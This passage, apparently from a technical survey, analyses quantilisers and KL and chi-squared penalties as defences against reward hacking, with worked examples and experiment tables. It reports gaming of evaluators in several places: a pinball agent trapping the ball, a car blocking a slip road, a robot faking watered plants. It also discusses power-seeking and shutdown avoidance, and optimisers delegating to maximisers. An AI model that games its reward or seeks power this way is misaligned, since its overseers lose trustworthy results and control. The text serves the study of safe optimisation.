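Suppose each flawed plan has a hidden cost of 100 and all other plans have none, so the average cost on the base distribution is 0.01. The flawed plans always fall in the top fraction q, so they make up 0.0001/q of it, and the expected cost is 0.01/q, which equals the bound.

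| q | Chance of a flawed plan | Mean U | Mean V without the flaw | Expected cost | Mean V with the flaw | Mean V, best-of-N with N = 1/q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 2.50 | 1.24 | 0.10 | 1.14 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 3.94 | 1.88 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| 0.001 | 10% | 6.32 | 2.38 | 10.00 | −7.8 | −7.4 |

Mean V with the flaw is slightly below the difference between the two columns before it, because flawed plans also displace ordinary plans.

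The quantiliser beats best-of-N in the first two rows, although both obey the same cap, because it gives every plan in the top fraction the full N-fold increase in probability. Best-of-N gives the full increase only to plans at the very top of the ranking and leaves some probability on mediocre ones. Most of the gap between 0.76 and 0.87 can be closed by drawing 1,000 plans and choosing among the best ten, instead of drawing 100 and taking the best.

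In the last row, the quantiliser does slightly worse because it picks flawed plans 10% of the time, compared with 9.5% for best-of-1,000. At q = 0.0001 it picks only flawed plans, while best-of-10,000 picks them 63% of the time. The quantiliser's KL divergence from the base distribution, log(1/q), is also larger. At q = 0.01 it is 4.6, compared with 3.6 for best-of-100.

With the best setting for each method, the quantiliser reaches a true utility of about 1.27 (at q = 0.035), compared with 1.14 for best-of-N. If the flawed plan had V = −1,000, the quantiliser would reach 0.50 (at q = 0.24), compared with 0.33 for best-of-N. The advantage is modest, and choosing q well still requires some knowledge of the flaw.

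Designers who don't know about the flaw have much less information. They might estimate from a labelled sample that the evaluator overrates base plans by 0.41 on average, counting underestimates as zero. Almost all of that comes from ordinary noise. The bound then gives its highest guarantee at q = 0.4, a true utility of at least 0.34, while the actual value is 0.66. At q = 0.1, the guarantee is −1.6, although the quantiliser does well. A designer who trusted only the guarantee would therefore search much less than they should in this example.

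Even an estimate of 0.41 is optimistic, because most samples of 1,000 plans include no flawed plans. Leaving them out hardly changes the average here. If the flawed plans were a thousand times worse, leaving them out would change the average by about 10, but most samples would look the same.

### When the evaluator can also underrate plans

Taylor's cost is never negative. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, asked what happens when the missing part of the utility function can be good as well as bad. Carey calls this part the implicit reward, which equals V − U, or −X in the notation used here.

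Some link between the base distribution and the implicit reward is necessary, since otherwise no strategy could promise anything. Carey assumes that people demonstrate the task and calls their demonstrations k-adequate if

E_B[V − U] ≥ −k.

This means that the evaluator overrates the demonstrated plans by at most k on average. The idea is that a good teacher who leaves something out of the instructions will still show it in the demonstrations. For example, even if no one tells a household robot to keep off the flower beds, the people it watches should be walking around them.

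Carey then looks for the strategy with the best guaranteed performance under three assumptions about the implicit reward.

**Bounded above.** Suppose the evaluator never underrates a plan by more than c. A q-quantiliser then has

E_Q[V] ≥ E_Q[U] − k/q − c(1 − q)/q,

and some quantiliser has the best guarantee of any strategy. Setting c = 0 gives Taylor's result. The extra term can be large. With k = 0.1, c = 1 and q = 0.1, the possible loss is 10, of which 9 comes from c. This is because k measures a net average, in which underestimates can hide overestimates, and the quantiliser may keep the overrated plans while dropping the underrated ones that balanced them.

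In this case, the best q depends on how quickly scores improve as q shrinks. The possible loss grows in proportion to 1/q. If scores on the base distribution have a finite average, the mean score of the selected plans grows more slowly than 1/q as q approaches zero, so for any positive k, some q above zero gives the best guarantee. If all plans score about the same, imitation is best, because selection adds risk for little or no gain.

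**Bounded below.** Suppose instead that the evaluator never overrates a plan by more than c, but may underrate it by any amount. Maximising then guarantees the top score minus c, and imitation guarantees the average score minus k. No strategy can guarantee more than the better of those two, so quantilising has no advantage in the worst case. (Carey words this theorem more strongly, but the proof supports this version.) In the running example, if we take 20 as the highest score and 120 as the largest error, maximising guarantees −100 and imitation guarantees −0.01, which are exactly what those strategies get.

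If the error is unbounded in either direction, only exact imitation has any guarantee. For example, people might choose two plans equally often, while a system chooses the first 51% of the time. If the first plan has a hidden loss of a million and the second a hidden gain of a million, the demonstrations average out to zero, but the system loses 20,000 on average.

The running example strictly belongs to the unbounded case, because normally distributed errors have no limit. Taylor's bound still holds there because it uses a different measurement, the average overestimate with underestimates counted as zero, so underestimates can't cancel overestimates. But designers need V for individual plans to measure this average, whereas Carey's premise only concerns how good the demonstrations are overall.

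The task determines which case applies. For a system that acts freely in the world, ordinary human actions may have large, unforeseen consequences, good or bad, which suggests the unbounded case. MIRI acknowledges a related weakness, that quantilisers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad. Suppose half of all ordinary plans have a hidden value of +1,000 and the other half −1,000. Counting good plans as zero, the average hidden loss is 500, so with q = 0.5 the guarantee allows an average loss of 1,000. The quantiliser could choose only harmful plans without violating the guarantee.

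Quantilising looks better suited to narrow tasks where a modest improvement on human performance is enough and good side effects don't matter much. Even then, people must either write down everything important or show it in their behaviour.

### Experiments with games and a hopping robot

Carey tested quantilisers in three simulated environments with evaluators written by hand. Each one rewarded something that sounds reasonable but isn't quite the goal.

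| Environment | Demonstrations | Learned utility's stand-in, U | True utility, V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | how far right the car is | −1 for each step until it reaches the goal |
| Hopper | 3,835 | average forward lean | time upright plus distance travelled |
| Video Pinball | 380 | game score | game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball |

In Mountain Car, a car between two hills has to reach a finish line. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot. Video Pinball has a known exploit in which the player traps the ball between two bumpers and nudges the table to keep it there, scoring points indefinitely.

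To build each quantiliser, Carey ranked the human demonstrations by U, kept the top fraction (from 50% down to 1%), and trained a neural network to imitate it. Carey compared the quantilisers with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and a reinforcement-learning agent trained to maximise U.

The maximisers gamed the evaluator in all three environments. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilisers achieved higher true utility than the maximisers every time.

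The quantilisers did less well against plain imitation than against the maximisers. In Hopper, the quantiliser with q = 0.01 was substantially better than imitation, while those with larger q were about the same. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation. According to the paper's abstract, quantilising outperforms the baselines on these tasks, which is true of the maximisers but not of imitation.

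The results also don't match the theory, which gives a guarantee only for Video Pinball. That is the only one of the three environments in which the implicit reward has an upper limit, since the penalty can't be positive. But lowering q didn't clearly raise the game score there, and quantilising worked best in Hopper. A likely reason is that leaning forward went along with good performance in the human demonstrations, so ranking by lean selected better runs.

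Small samples probably contributed, since at q = 0.01 about 38 demonstrations remain in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball. The theorem applies to sampling exactly from the top of the base distribution, and a network trained on so few examples may behave quite differently. Carey names both the limited sample and the imperfect imitation as sources of error.

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, which trains agents on recorded behaviour, use the same filter as a simple baseline. *Decision Transformer* (2021) calls it percentile behaviour cloning and reports that it can match or beat other offline methods when data is plentiful. With little data, a method that learns from all the recordings could do better. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) explains this theoretically by showing that the filter discards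 what could be learned about the environment from poor runs. Its analysis also requires the demonstrator to have some minimum chance of a top result from every situation. Without that, the filter could favour runs that began in an easy position.

Tests on a physical robot likewise found no gain. In *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source* (2022), keeping the best 90% of recordings slightly lowered the average score on tasks of reaching, sliding and lifting. On the hardest task, keeping only the best half lowered the average score from 0.82 to 0.72. The spread between runs was larger than these differences. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) adds that the method can't exceed the best performance in the data.

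These studies ranked recordings by the real reward, so U and V were the same. They measure the harm filtering does by discarding data, but provide little evidence on whether it protects against a bad evaluator.

### Finding a base distribution worth sampling from

A quantiliser multiplies the base distribution's risk, so the base distribution has to be safe. *Embedded Agency* compares a safe base distribution to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. An apple picked at random is almost certainly fine, even if nobody checks it. But the comparison assumes that such a heap is available, and *Embedded Agency* also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from.

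Human behaviour is the usual choice of base distribution. Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, considers obtaining this distribution by training a language model on human text and prompting it to write as a good person who wants to accomplish the task. A single sample is then about as safe and capable as a person, so it probably won't solve quantum chemistry. Prompting for an extremely capable person increases both ability and potential for harm.

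Selecting among many samples has a similar effect. The highest-scoring plan might be the model's imitation of a brilliant biologist on an unusually good day, or of a deceptive AI pretending to be one. Jermyn concludes that quantilising adds little to the underlying model, because anything that makes it more powerful also increases the danger.

A commenter on the post rejects that comparison between quantilisers and the generative model they sample from, and argues that quantilisers only need to be safer than other kinds of optimiser when the data is safe and the task needs little filtering. The commenter also expects unsafe data to matter more than the statistical downside of filtering.

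How much filtering a task needs depends on how often the base distribution produces a good plan. If one human attempt in a million succeeds, q must be near one in a million for the quantiliser to succeed reliably. The base distribution's average harm must then be a million times smaller than the harm the designers would accept. That is plausible for harmless puzzles but much less so for plans that affect many people.

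Designers can sometimes make good plans more common by changing the task. For example, they might ask for a single paperclip, provide wire and a bending tool, and cap the score at one paperclip. A person could easily do this, so many ordinary plans would get the maximum score and q could stay large. Quantilising doesn't help if every high-scoring plan is harmful, because then no choice of q separates good plans from harmful ones.

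An accurate model of human behaviour can also be too predictable. If a person's next action is nearly certain, the base distribution contains only one likely plan, and the quantiliser has no real alternatives to select from. The person could add variety by deliberately acting at random, but it isn't obvious how to do that for a complicated plan. Abram Demski's recursive quantilisation would have the system learn the base distribution from feedback.

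Another worry is that a quantiliser might hand its task to a maximiser. Building a maximiser can be an excellent plan for an agent that only needs to reach some minimum score. MIRI answers that a quantiliser will rarely do this if it is very unlikely under the base distribution. If people would build such a system once in a billion attempts, the cap means that a quantiliser with q = 0.001 would do so at most once in a million. The initial probability might be much higher for a base distribution trained on the work of AI researchers.

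### Risk over many decisions

The guarantee covers only one decision. If a system quantilises each of n decisions, a particular sequence of choices can become (1/q)^n times more likely than under the base distribution. With q = 0.5, this factor exceeds one million after 20 decisions.

For example, a system might pick a number between 0 and 1 twice and receive that number as its score each time, with all numbers equally likely under the base distribution. If it samples from the top eighth each time, both numbers are above 0.875 and the total averages 1.875, but such pairs are 64 times likelier than under the base distribution. If it instead samples from the top eighth of all pairs, ranked by total, the total is at least 1.5 and averages 1.67, and no pair becomes more than eight times likelier. Treating the decisions together therefore lowers the average score but preserves the original guarantee.

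The larger factor matters when harm depends on a combination of decisions. If the total harm is just the sum of the separate harms from each decision, quantilising each one multiplies the total by at most 1/q, however many there are. For example, a trading system might buy or sell one share every minute while another computer records each purchase as 0 and each sale as 1, then runs the record as a program after a million minutes. Each trade is ordinary, but the right sequence could start a dangerous AI. This example is far-fetched, but it shows that checking each action against normal behaviour isn't enough.

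The additive assumption also allows a version for systems that move among a fixed set of states. If the hidden penalty depends only on the current state, the cap can limit how much more often the system visits each state than a reference policy does. An algorithm can then find, in a reasonable time, the policy with the best guarantee, so quantilising here isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

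Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, also studied quantilising agents that act over many steps. Their agent needs a threshold set in advance, and they did not determine when it could adjust that threshold itself as it learned.

The same multiplication happens when developers train a model on its own best outputs. Another reply to Jermyn suggests doing this deliberately, so that a model's concept of good biology research improves over time. If each round keeps the top half and the model learns to reproduce it, ten rounds can make some outputs 1,024 times as likely as at the start. The final model can therefore end up far from the original base distribution even if each round changes it only slightly.

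### Is it just a maximiser with a short message?

Another objection is that a quantiliser amounts to a perfect maximiser that can output only about log₂(1/q) bits, which is 6.6 bits for q = 0.01 and 10 bits for q = 0.001. Researchers had already considered controlling a powerful AI by narrowing its output channel and generally found the idea unsatisfactory, so on this view quantilisers fail too.

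One half of the argument uses a fixed, numbered list of plans that look like random draws from the base distribution. A plan from the top fraction q will probably appear within a small multiple of 1/q entries. Specifying its number takes about log₂(1/q) bits, so a maximiser with that many bits of output, plus a constant, can do at least as well as the quantiliser.

The other half of the argument starts from a maximiser that can send n bits. If the base distribution favours plans with short descriptions, any plan that fits in n bits has a probability of roughly 2^(−n). A quantiliser with q slightly below that must choose something that scores at least as well as the maximiser's plan.

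This works as a comparison of power but is much less informative about safety. A maximiser that chooses from a numbered list of base samples is doing best-of-N, which stays within the quantiliser's cap, but a maximiser that can send any short message is not bound by that cap. If six bits are enough to start a harmful program that people would run once in a trillion attempts, the maximiser may run it every time, whereas a quantiliser with q = 0.01 would run it at most once in ten billion attempts. The second half of the argument avoids this difference by assuming that short descriptions are likely under the base distribution, which may not be true of human behaviour.

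The constants also matter. Ten extra bits are negligible next to a long computer program, but they make q about a thousand times smaller and the permitted harm about a thousand times larger.

The objection is more convincing as a point about usefulness. Seven bits of selection is not much, and sampling from the top 1% takes at least 100 draws on average for each plan in that group. Jermyn doubts that this can compete with using a bigger model or training it for longer.

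### Do quantilisers seek power?

Some researchers expect capable AI systems to seek power, meaning to keep many options open and avoid shutdown, because that helps with most goals. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that giving up maximisation isn't enough by itself to remove this tendency.

The argument is based on counting goals. In a version of Pac-Man with three possible outcomes, the player is eaten by a ghost, reaches a cherry or reaches an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. A maximiser dies under the two assignments that give death the highest utility and stays alive under the other four.

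This result depends on retargetability. A decision rule is retargetable from death to survival if, whenever its utility function leads it to choose death, swapping some of the utilities makes it choose survival. If there are n such swaps, each leading to a different utility function, then among all the rearrangements of any utility function, at least n times as many favour survival as favour death. Here n is 2. Survival counts as power-seeking because it leaves more outcomes available.

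Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), classes quantilisers as retargetable rules when the base distribution is uniform over the outcomes. In the Pac-Man example, a quantiliser with q = 1/3 is a maximiser. With q = 2/3, it picks one of the two best outcomes at random, so it dies half the time if death is one of them and never otherwise.

A uniform base distribution removes most of the protection a quantiliser is meant to provide, because it makes bizarre plans as likely as ordinary ones. Suppose instead that the base distribution gives death a probability of 98% and each fruit 1%. A quantiliser with q = 0.5 then survives at most 4% of the time, whatever the utilities are. No rearrangement of the utilities makes survival more likely than death, so the quantiliser isn't retargetable and the theorem doesn't apply.

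The result applies to quantilisers, but its importance depends on the base distribution. If people almost never produce plans for seizing control, a quantiliser will rarely choose one under any utility function. But people routinely acquire money and influence and try to stay alive, and a quantiliser based on their behaviour could do the same. Turner and Tadepalli also count utility functions without showing which ones training would produce, and they present as speculation the claim that future systems would take power from humanity.

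### Training one

Nobody appears to have trained a quantiliser with this guarantee in mind at the scale of a modern language model. Carey's networks for Mountain Car and Hopper had two layers of 20 units each. LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization*, last edited in December 2024, calls the quantiliser more a theoretical tool than a practical design. In a 2026 discussion on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, someone who proposed risk-averse AIs called training a quantiliser an open problem.

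For moderate values of q, no special training is necessary, because a system can sample plans, score them and choose among the best. Developers who already use best-of-N could easily switch to choosing at random from the top few answers. To avoid generating hundreds of answers for every request, they could train a second model to imitate the selected ones, as Carey did with demonstrations. The guarantee would hold for the second model only as far as it imitated them accurately, and accuracy on average wouldn't be enough. A model that reproduced the selected plans almost perfectly but produced a catastrophic plan once in 10,000 times could exceed the cap on that plan's probability by any factor.

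For very small q, sampling is too slow and the system has to search for good plans directly. One suggestion is to train a second model to bet on whether a plan came from the optimiser or from the base distribution, and to penalise the optimiser when the bets succeed. Another is to train a model of the hidden cost alongside the optimiser to find harms that the optimiser has made more likely. Either method would protect only against differences that the added model can learn to detect, which is a weaker guarantee than a cap on how much more likely any plan can become.

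## Penalties for leaving the base distribution

Developers who train language models rarely cap how much likelier a plan can become, as a quantiliser does. They usually let the model move anywhere and charge it for the distance. Training then aims to maximise

E_P[U] − β · KL(P‖B),

where P is the distribution of the trained model's plans and β sets the price of moving away. As *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out, the objective has the same form whether U comes from human preferences or from an automatic check of correctness.

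### What a KL penalty rewards

This objective has an exact solution. Define a new distribution

P*(a) = B(a) · e^(U(a)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of B(a) · e^(U(a)/β) over all plans. Rearranging gives U(a) = β · log(P*(a)/B(a)) + β · log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β · log Z − β · KL(P‖P*).

Only the second term depends on P. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so P* is the unique best choice whenever Z is finite. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof. Physicists knew the solution as the Boltzmann distribution long before language models existed, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

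Each additional β points of score multiplies a plan's probability by e, before dividing by the constant Z. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as a Bayesian update, with B as the prior and e^(U/β) as the strength of the evidence for each plan. On this interpretation, overrating a plan by 10β points is equivalent to adding false evidence that favours it by a factor of about 22,000.

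The table uses the same five plans as the earlier quantiliser example. With β = 2.33, the KL-penalised policy has the same average score as the quantiliser, 4.40.

| Plan | Score U | Base probability | Quantiliser, q = 0.2 | KL penalty, β = 2.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.258 |
| B | 5 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.186 |
| C | 3 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.197 |
| D | 2 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.192 |
| E | 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.167 |
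| KL divergence | | | 1.26 | 0.58 |
| Chi-squared divergence | | | 2.75 | 3.16 |

The KL-penalised policy has a lower KL divergence from the base distribution than the quantiliser, but it achieves this by making plan A 13 times more likely, compared with only five times for the quantiliser.

Plan C lies only partly inside the quantiliser's top fifth. If the cutoff instead falls between two plans, every plan the quantiliser can choose is 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution. The quantiliser's KL divergence from the base distribution is then log(1/q), and its chi-squared divergence is 1/q − 1. For q = 0.01, these are about 4.6 and 99.

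Any policy that obeys the quantiliser's cap stays within those two limits, but some policies within the limits break the cap. If a plan has a base probability of one in 10,000, the cap for q = 0.01 lets a system choose it up to 1% of the time. A chi-squared limit of 99 allows up to about 10%, and a KL limit of 4.6 allows up to about 57%.

### Exponential and linear reweighting

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the exponential solution by setting the derivative of the objective to zero. The same step with a penalty of λ · χ²(P‖B) gives

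P(a)/B(a) = 1 + (U(a) − c)/(2λ),

or zero where that is negative, with c chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Under this penalty a plan's probability grows in a straight line with its score instead of exponentially.

The difference is large in the running example, where one plan in 10,000 has U = 20 and V = −100. The best β for the KL penalty is about 12.5, which gives an average true utility of only 0.03. Lowering β further soon puts too much weight on the flawed plans. The best chi-squared penalty reaches 0.53. Best-of-N reached 1.14 and the quantiliser 1.27, because both use only the ranking of the scores, so it makes no difference whether the top plan scores 6 or 20. Capping scores at 5 raises the KL penalty's average to about 0.5.

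These figures describe exact optima. A short training run may do much better because it barely affects very rare plans, but the penalty doesn't provide that protection. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked much like stopping early, and a more recent experiment supports this. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports training Llama-3.1-8B against a 14-billion-parameter judge with penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. Scores from a stronger judge, standing in for V, showed similar reward hacking at every weight. Kwa and colleagues also proved that when errors are heavy-tailed, a small KL divergence doesn't rule out a large but worthless gain in score.

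### Reward hacking as doing worse than the base policy

A chi-squared penalty comes with a guarantee that a KL penalty lacks. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) derives this guarantee from a single number, the correlation between U and V on the base distribution. The paper covers tasks that take many steps, where U and V score each action in each situation. The base distribution is then the distribution of situations that a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, encounters and the actions it takes in them.

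U is an r-correlated proxy for V if its correlation with V under the base policy is r, for some r above zero. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy achieves a lower true utility than the base policy. Each part of this definition addresses a problem with earlier ones. If no correlation were required, optimising the exact opposite of V would count as reward hacking, though nobody would have called it a proxy for V. The comparison to a base policy makes clear how bad a result has to be. An earlier definition, by Skalse and colleagues, was so strict that a proxy counted as unhackable only if it was equivalent to the true reward up to scaling.

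In one simulation, a few automated cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true utility falls as commuting time rises, and the proxy is the average speed of all vehicles. In normal traffic the two are correlated. But an automated car can raise the average speed by stopping permanently on the slip road, which blocks the cars behind it and keeps the motorway clear.

This definition is more lenient than that of "overoptimisation". In the running example, best-of-100 is well past the peak but still beats the base distribution, so it doesn't count as reward hacking, while best-of-1,000 does.

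### The guarantee

Measure the gains in U and V in standard deviations under the base policy, and write g for the gain in U. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

gain in V ≥ (g − √((1 − r²) · χ²(P‖B))) / r.

We can see why by rescaling U and V to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy B. The part of the rescaled U that V doesn't explain, U − rV, has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from B to P can raise the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². So at most √((1 − r²)χ²) of the gain in U can be spurious, and the rest must come from V.

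Suppose r = 0.6 and training has raised the proxy by 1.8 standard deviations. At a chi-squared divergence of 4, error could account for up to √(1 − 0.36) × √4 = 1.6 of that gain. Dividing the remaining 0.2 by 0.6 guarantees that true utility has risen by at least about 0.33 standard deviations. At a divergence of 9 with the same proxy gain, error could account for up to 2.4. The lower bound is then (1.8 − 2.4) / 0.6 = −1, so true utility could have fallen by as much as one standard deviation.

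A proxy gain can never exceed √χ², so the range of gains that carry a guarantee is fairly narrow. With r = 0.6, the gain must be between 80% and 100% of √χ². The lower limit is 44% with r = 0.9 and 95% with r = 0.3. A quantiliser with normally distributed scores reaches at most 80%, at q = 0.5, so it needs a correlation just above 0.6 to get any guarantee from this theorem.

The bound also suggests maximising E_P[U] − λ√χ²(P‖B), with λ = σ_U · √(1 − r²), where σ_U is the standard deviation of U under the base policy. The penalty weight λ is smaller for a better proxy, which has a higher r.

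### Counting the states a policy reaches

The usual KL penalty for language models compares the actions that two policies choose in the same situation. The theorem instead requires a policy's occupancy measure, which is the share of time the policy spends on each combination of situation and action, with later steps counting for less.

In a simulation of diabetes care, the system doses insulin, and the proxy puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health. A policy can give slightly less insulin at each step, so that each action is close to the base policy's. But the shortfall accumulates, and the patient's blood glucose ends up far above the healthy range. A penalty on actions stays small, while a penalty on occupancy is much larger because glucose seldom gets that high under the base policy.

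Laidlaw and colleagues proved that for any correlation r below 1 and almost any penalty on differences between actions, there is a task where some policy improves the penalised score and lowers true utility. In their construction, the base policy sometimes leaves a good state for a bad one and can't return. Suppose the base policy leaves with a probability of 1% per step and the new policy with a probability of 2%. The KL divergence between their actions in the good state is just 0.004, but with a discount of 1% per step, the good state's share of the time spent in the two states drops from a half to a third.

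The two kinds of penalty are identical for a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt, because the model doesn't influence which prompt comes next. They differ once a model holds a conversation or uses tools, because its early actions then affect the inputs it receives later.

Occupancy is harder to measure than action probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's, then use its output to estimate how much more likely each combination of state and action is under the new policy. Like the betting model suggested for quantilisers with very small q, this method penalises only the differences that the network can detect.

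### Results in traffic, medicine and language

The experiments compared penalties in several simulated tasks. For the language task, a 1.4-billion-parameter model learned from a 70-million-parameter evaluator, and an 8-billion-parameter evaluator served as V. The table gives median true utility over five runs at the best penalty weight. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Policy | Traffic | Glucose | Pandemic | Language model |
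|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.26 | 16.37 |
| Trained on U, no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | −29.57 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | −12.20 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −1.29 | −74.8 | −12.29 | 16.94 |
| KL penalty on states and actions | −1.25 | −48.9 | −11.73 | as for actions |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 | −11.17 | as for actions |
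| Trained on V | −0.93 | −43.4 | −2.65 | not run |

Training without a penalty went very badly in every task. In the traffic and glucose tasks, the chi-squared penalty on states and actions achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on V itself. For glucose, whether the penalty applied to states or actions mattered far more than whether it used KL or chi-squared. Penalties on actions alone gave no improvement over the base policy.

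For the language model, the two penalties reached similar peak performance, but chi-squared was much easier to tune. It beat the base model at every weight tested from 0.0008 to 0.08, while the KL penalty beat it at only two of the weights tested, 0.025 and 0.08. Even at the KL penalty's best weight, one of the five runs collapsed, winning only 12% of comparisons with the base model. The chi-squared runs all won between 52% and 54%.

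One difficulty is that the researchers found the best weight by looking at V. In the traffic task, a weight of 0.00004 gave −1.15, while 0.00001 gave −54.35. The theory offers a starting point that doesn't require V at every step. The weight it prescribes is never above σ_U, and in the traffic task a weight of σ_U gave −1.85, better than the base policy. In the glucose task, however, σ_U gave −113.3, much worse than the base policy's −72.6. Exact optimisation couldn't have done worse than the base policy, since staying there was always an option, so the training or the divergence estimate must have failed.

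### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same correlation but treat the problem as a game. The system picks a policy, and an adversary then picks the true utility function that makes the policy look worst, out of all those whose correlation with the proxy is r. The adversary's best move has an exact formula, which leaves the system maximising

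r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ²(P‖B) − g²).

This is again a lower bound on the gain in V, in standard deviations. It comes from splitting V into a part that follows U and a leftover part that the adversary controls. The bound subtracts g² because the adversary can't exploit the divergence used to raise U.

In the worked example, with r = 0.6 and g = 1.8, the newer bound raises the guarantee from 0.33 to 0.38 at a divergence of 4 and reduces the possible loss from 1 to 0.84 at a divergence of 9. Both bounds are positive exactly when g exceeds √((1 − r²)χ²), so the newer one gives larger guarantees but doesn't extend them to any new policies.

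Liu and colleagues ran both methods on the same tasks. The last two rows give the worst true utility that the assumed correlation allows, in standard deviations above or below the base policy. Glucose scores are again in thousands. The base scores differ from those in the previous table because these are separate runs.

| | Traffic | Glucose | Pandemic | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True utility, base policy | −1,004 | −79.7 | −12.01 | 15.97 |
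| True utility, Laidlaw and colleagues' method | −666 | −49.7 | −12.84 | 16.51 |
| True utility, Liu and colleagues' method | −750 | −48.2 | −11.01 | 16.32 |
| Worst case, Laidlaw and colleagues' method | −19,600 | −27.5 | −5.3 million | −1.84 |
| Worst case, Liu and colleagues' method | −268 | −1.7 | −63 | −0.10 |

The worst case improved greatly, while true utility rose in two of the four tasks and fell in the other two. But every worst case is still below zero, and the base policy's is exactly zero, so plain imitation beats both methods on this measure. The trained policies outperformed the base policy in nearly every column, but the theorem didn't guarantee that they would.

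A second version of the method did produce guarantees. It assumes that V is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the gap between cars, and lets the adversary choose only the weights. The resulting policies had worst-case gains of 0.20 standard deviations on the traffic task and 0.65 on the pandemic task. The guarantee covers only rewards built from the listed features, and the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when Liu and colleagues rescored the policies using the features of the true reward, some of which were not used in training.

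### Knowing the correlation

Both methods need a value for r. Laidlaw and colleagues show that an evaluator with a small average squared error on the base distribution correlates highly with V. For instance, if the error is at most 40% of the variance of V, r is at least 0.6. Liu and colleagues suggest obtaining true scores for a sample of base behaviour, calculating the correlation, and using the lower end of its confidence interval.

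The running example shows how this can go wrong. Among ordinary plans, the correlation between U and V is 0.71. Including the flawed plans lowers it to 0.40, but most samples of 1,000 plans contain none of them, so a typical sample would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.67 to 0.74. If the flawed plans had V = −1,000, the true correlation would be slightly negative and U wouldn't qualify as a proxy. Correlation depends on squares and products of the scores, so a few extreme plans can dominate it.

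Assuming too low a correlation wasn't safe in practice, although in theory it should only make the system more cautious. Liu and colleagues trained policies at nine values of r, from 0.1 to 0.9, and converted each value into a penalty weight for the older method. The table shows how many of the nine settings beat the base policy on true utility. In the tomato task, a simulated robot waters plants but can also stand in a spot where they all appear watered.

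| Task | Laidlaw and colleagues' method | Liu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 7 | 2 |
| Glucose | 6 | 3 |
| Pandemic | 2 | 3 |
| Tomato watering | 0 | 5 |

Errors in estimating the occupancy are a more likely cause of the failures at low r than excessive caution, which is Liu and colleagues' explanation. A perfectly cautious system would copy the base policy, but at r = 0.1 their traffic policy did far worse than the base policy, with a worst case of about −34,000 standard deviations. They prove an error bound for the occupancy estimate that shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data.

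One practical advantage of their method is that they chose r without true scores, by comparing worst cases, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues used V to choose their penalty weights. This selection rule did reasonably well, though for glucose it picked r = 0.9, with a true score of −48.2, when r = 0.8 would have given −33.3.

### Starting from a poor base policy

All of these guarantees are relative to the base policy. A policy with a positive bound is nearly optimal if the base policy is. If the base policy is bad, the new one is only guaranteed to be no worse on average, and rare disasters can become more common even when the average improves.

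In the pandemic task, the base policy imitated a mixture of hand-written strategies and ones that governments had used. Training on V improved its score from −12.26 to −2.65. With the chi-squared penalty on states and actions, the score reached only −11.17, about a ninth of that improvement. The best variant, a KL penalty on states alone, reached −10.24. The good policies were evidently far from anything the base policy did, and a penalty on distance from the base policy blocks good policies as well as bad ones.

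If a good plan requires something the base policy never does, the chi-squared divergence is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. It is also difficult to keep a policy within what the base policy does. In traffic, policies trained by the older method spent about 0.04% of their time in combinations that the base policy never visited. Liu and colleagues halved this share by training the detecting network for longer, and their own policies spent no measurable time there.

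The bound can also miss an improvement that is close at hand. Laidlaw and colleagues constructed such tasks for every correlation between 0 and 1. In the case r = 0.5, three outcomes are equally common under the base policy:

| Outcome | U | V |
|---|---|---|
| Situation 1, action 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Situation 1, action 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Situation 2 | −1 | 0 |

Always choosing action 1 is plainly right, because it raises U by 0.41 standard deviations and V by 0.82. But the chi-squared divergence is 2/3, so error could account for a gain in U of up to 0.71, and the bound is negative. Shifting part of the way towards action 1 doesn't help, because the proxy gain and √χ² shrink in proportion.

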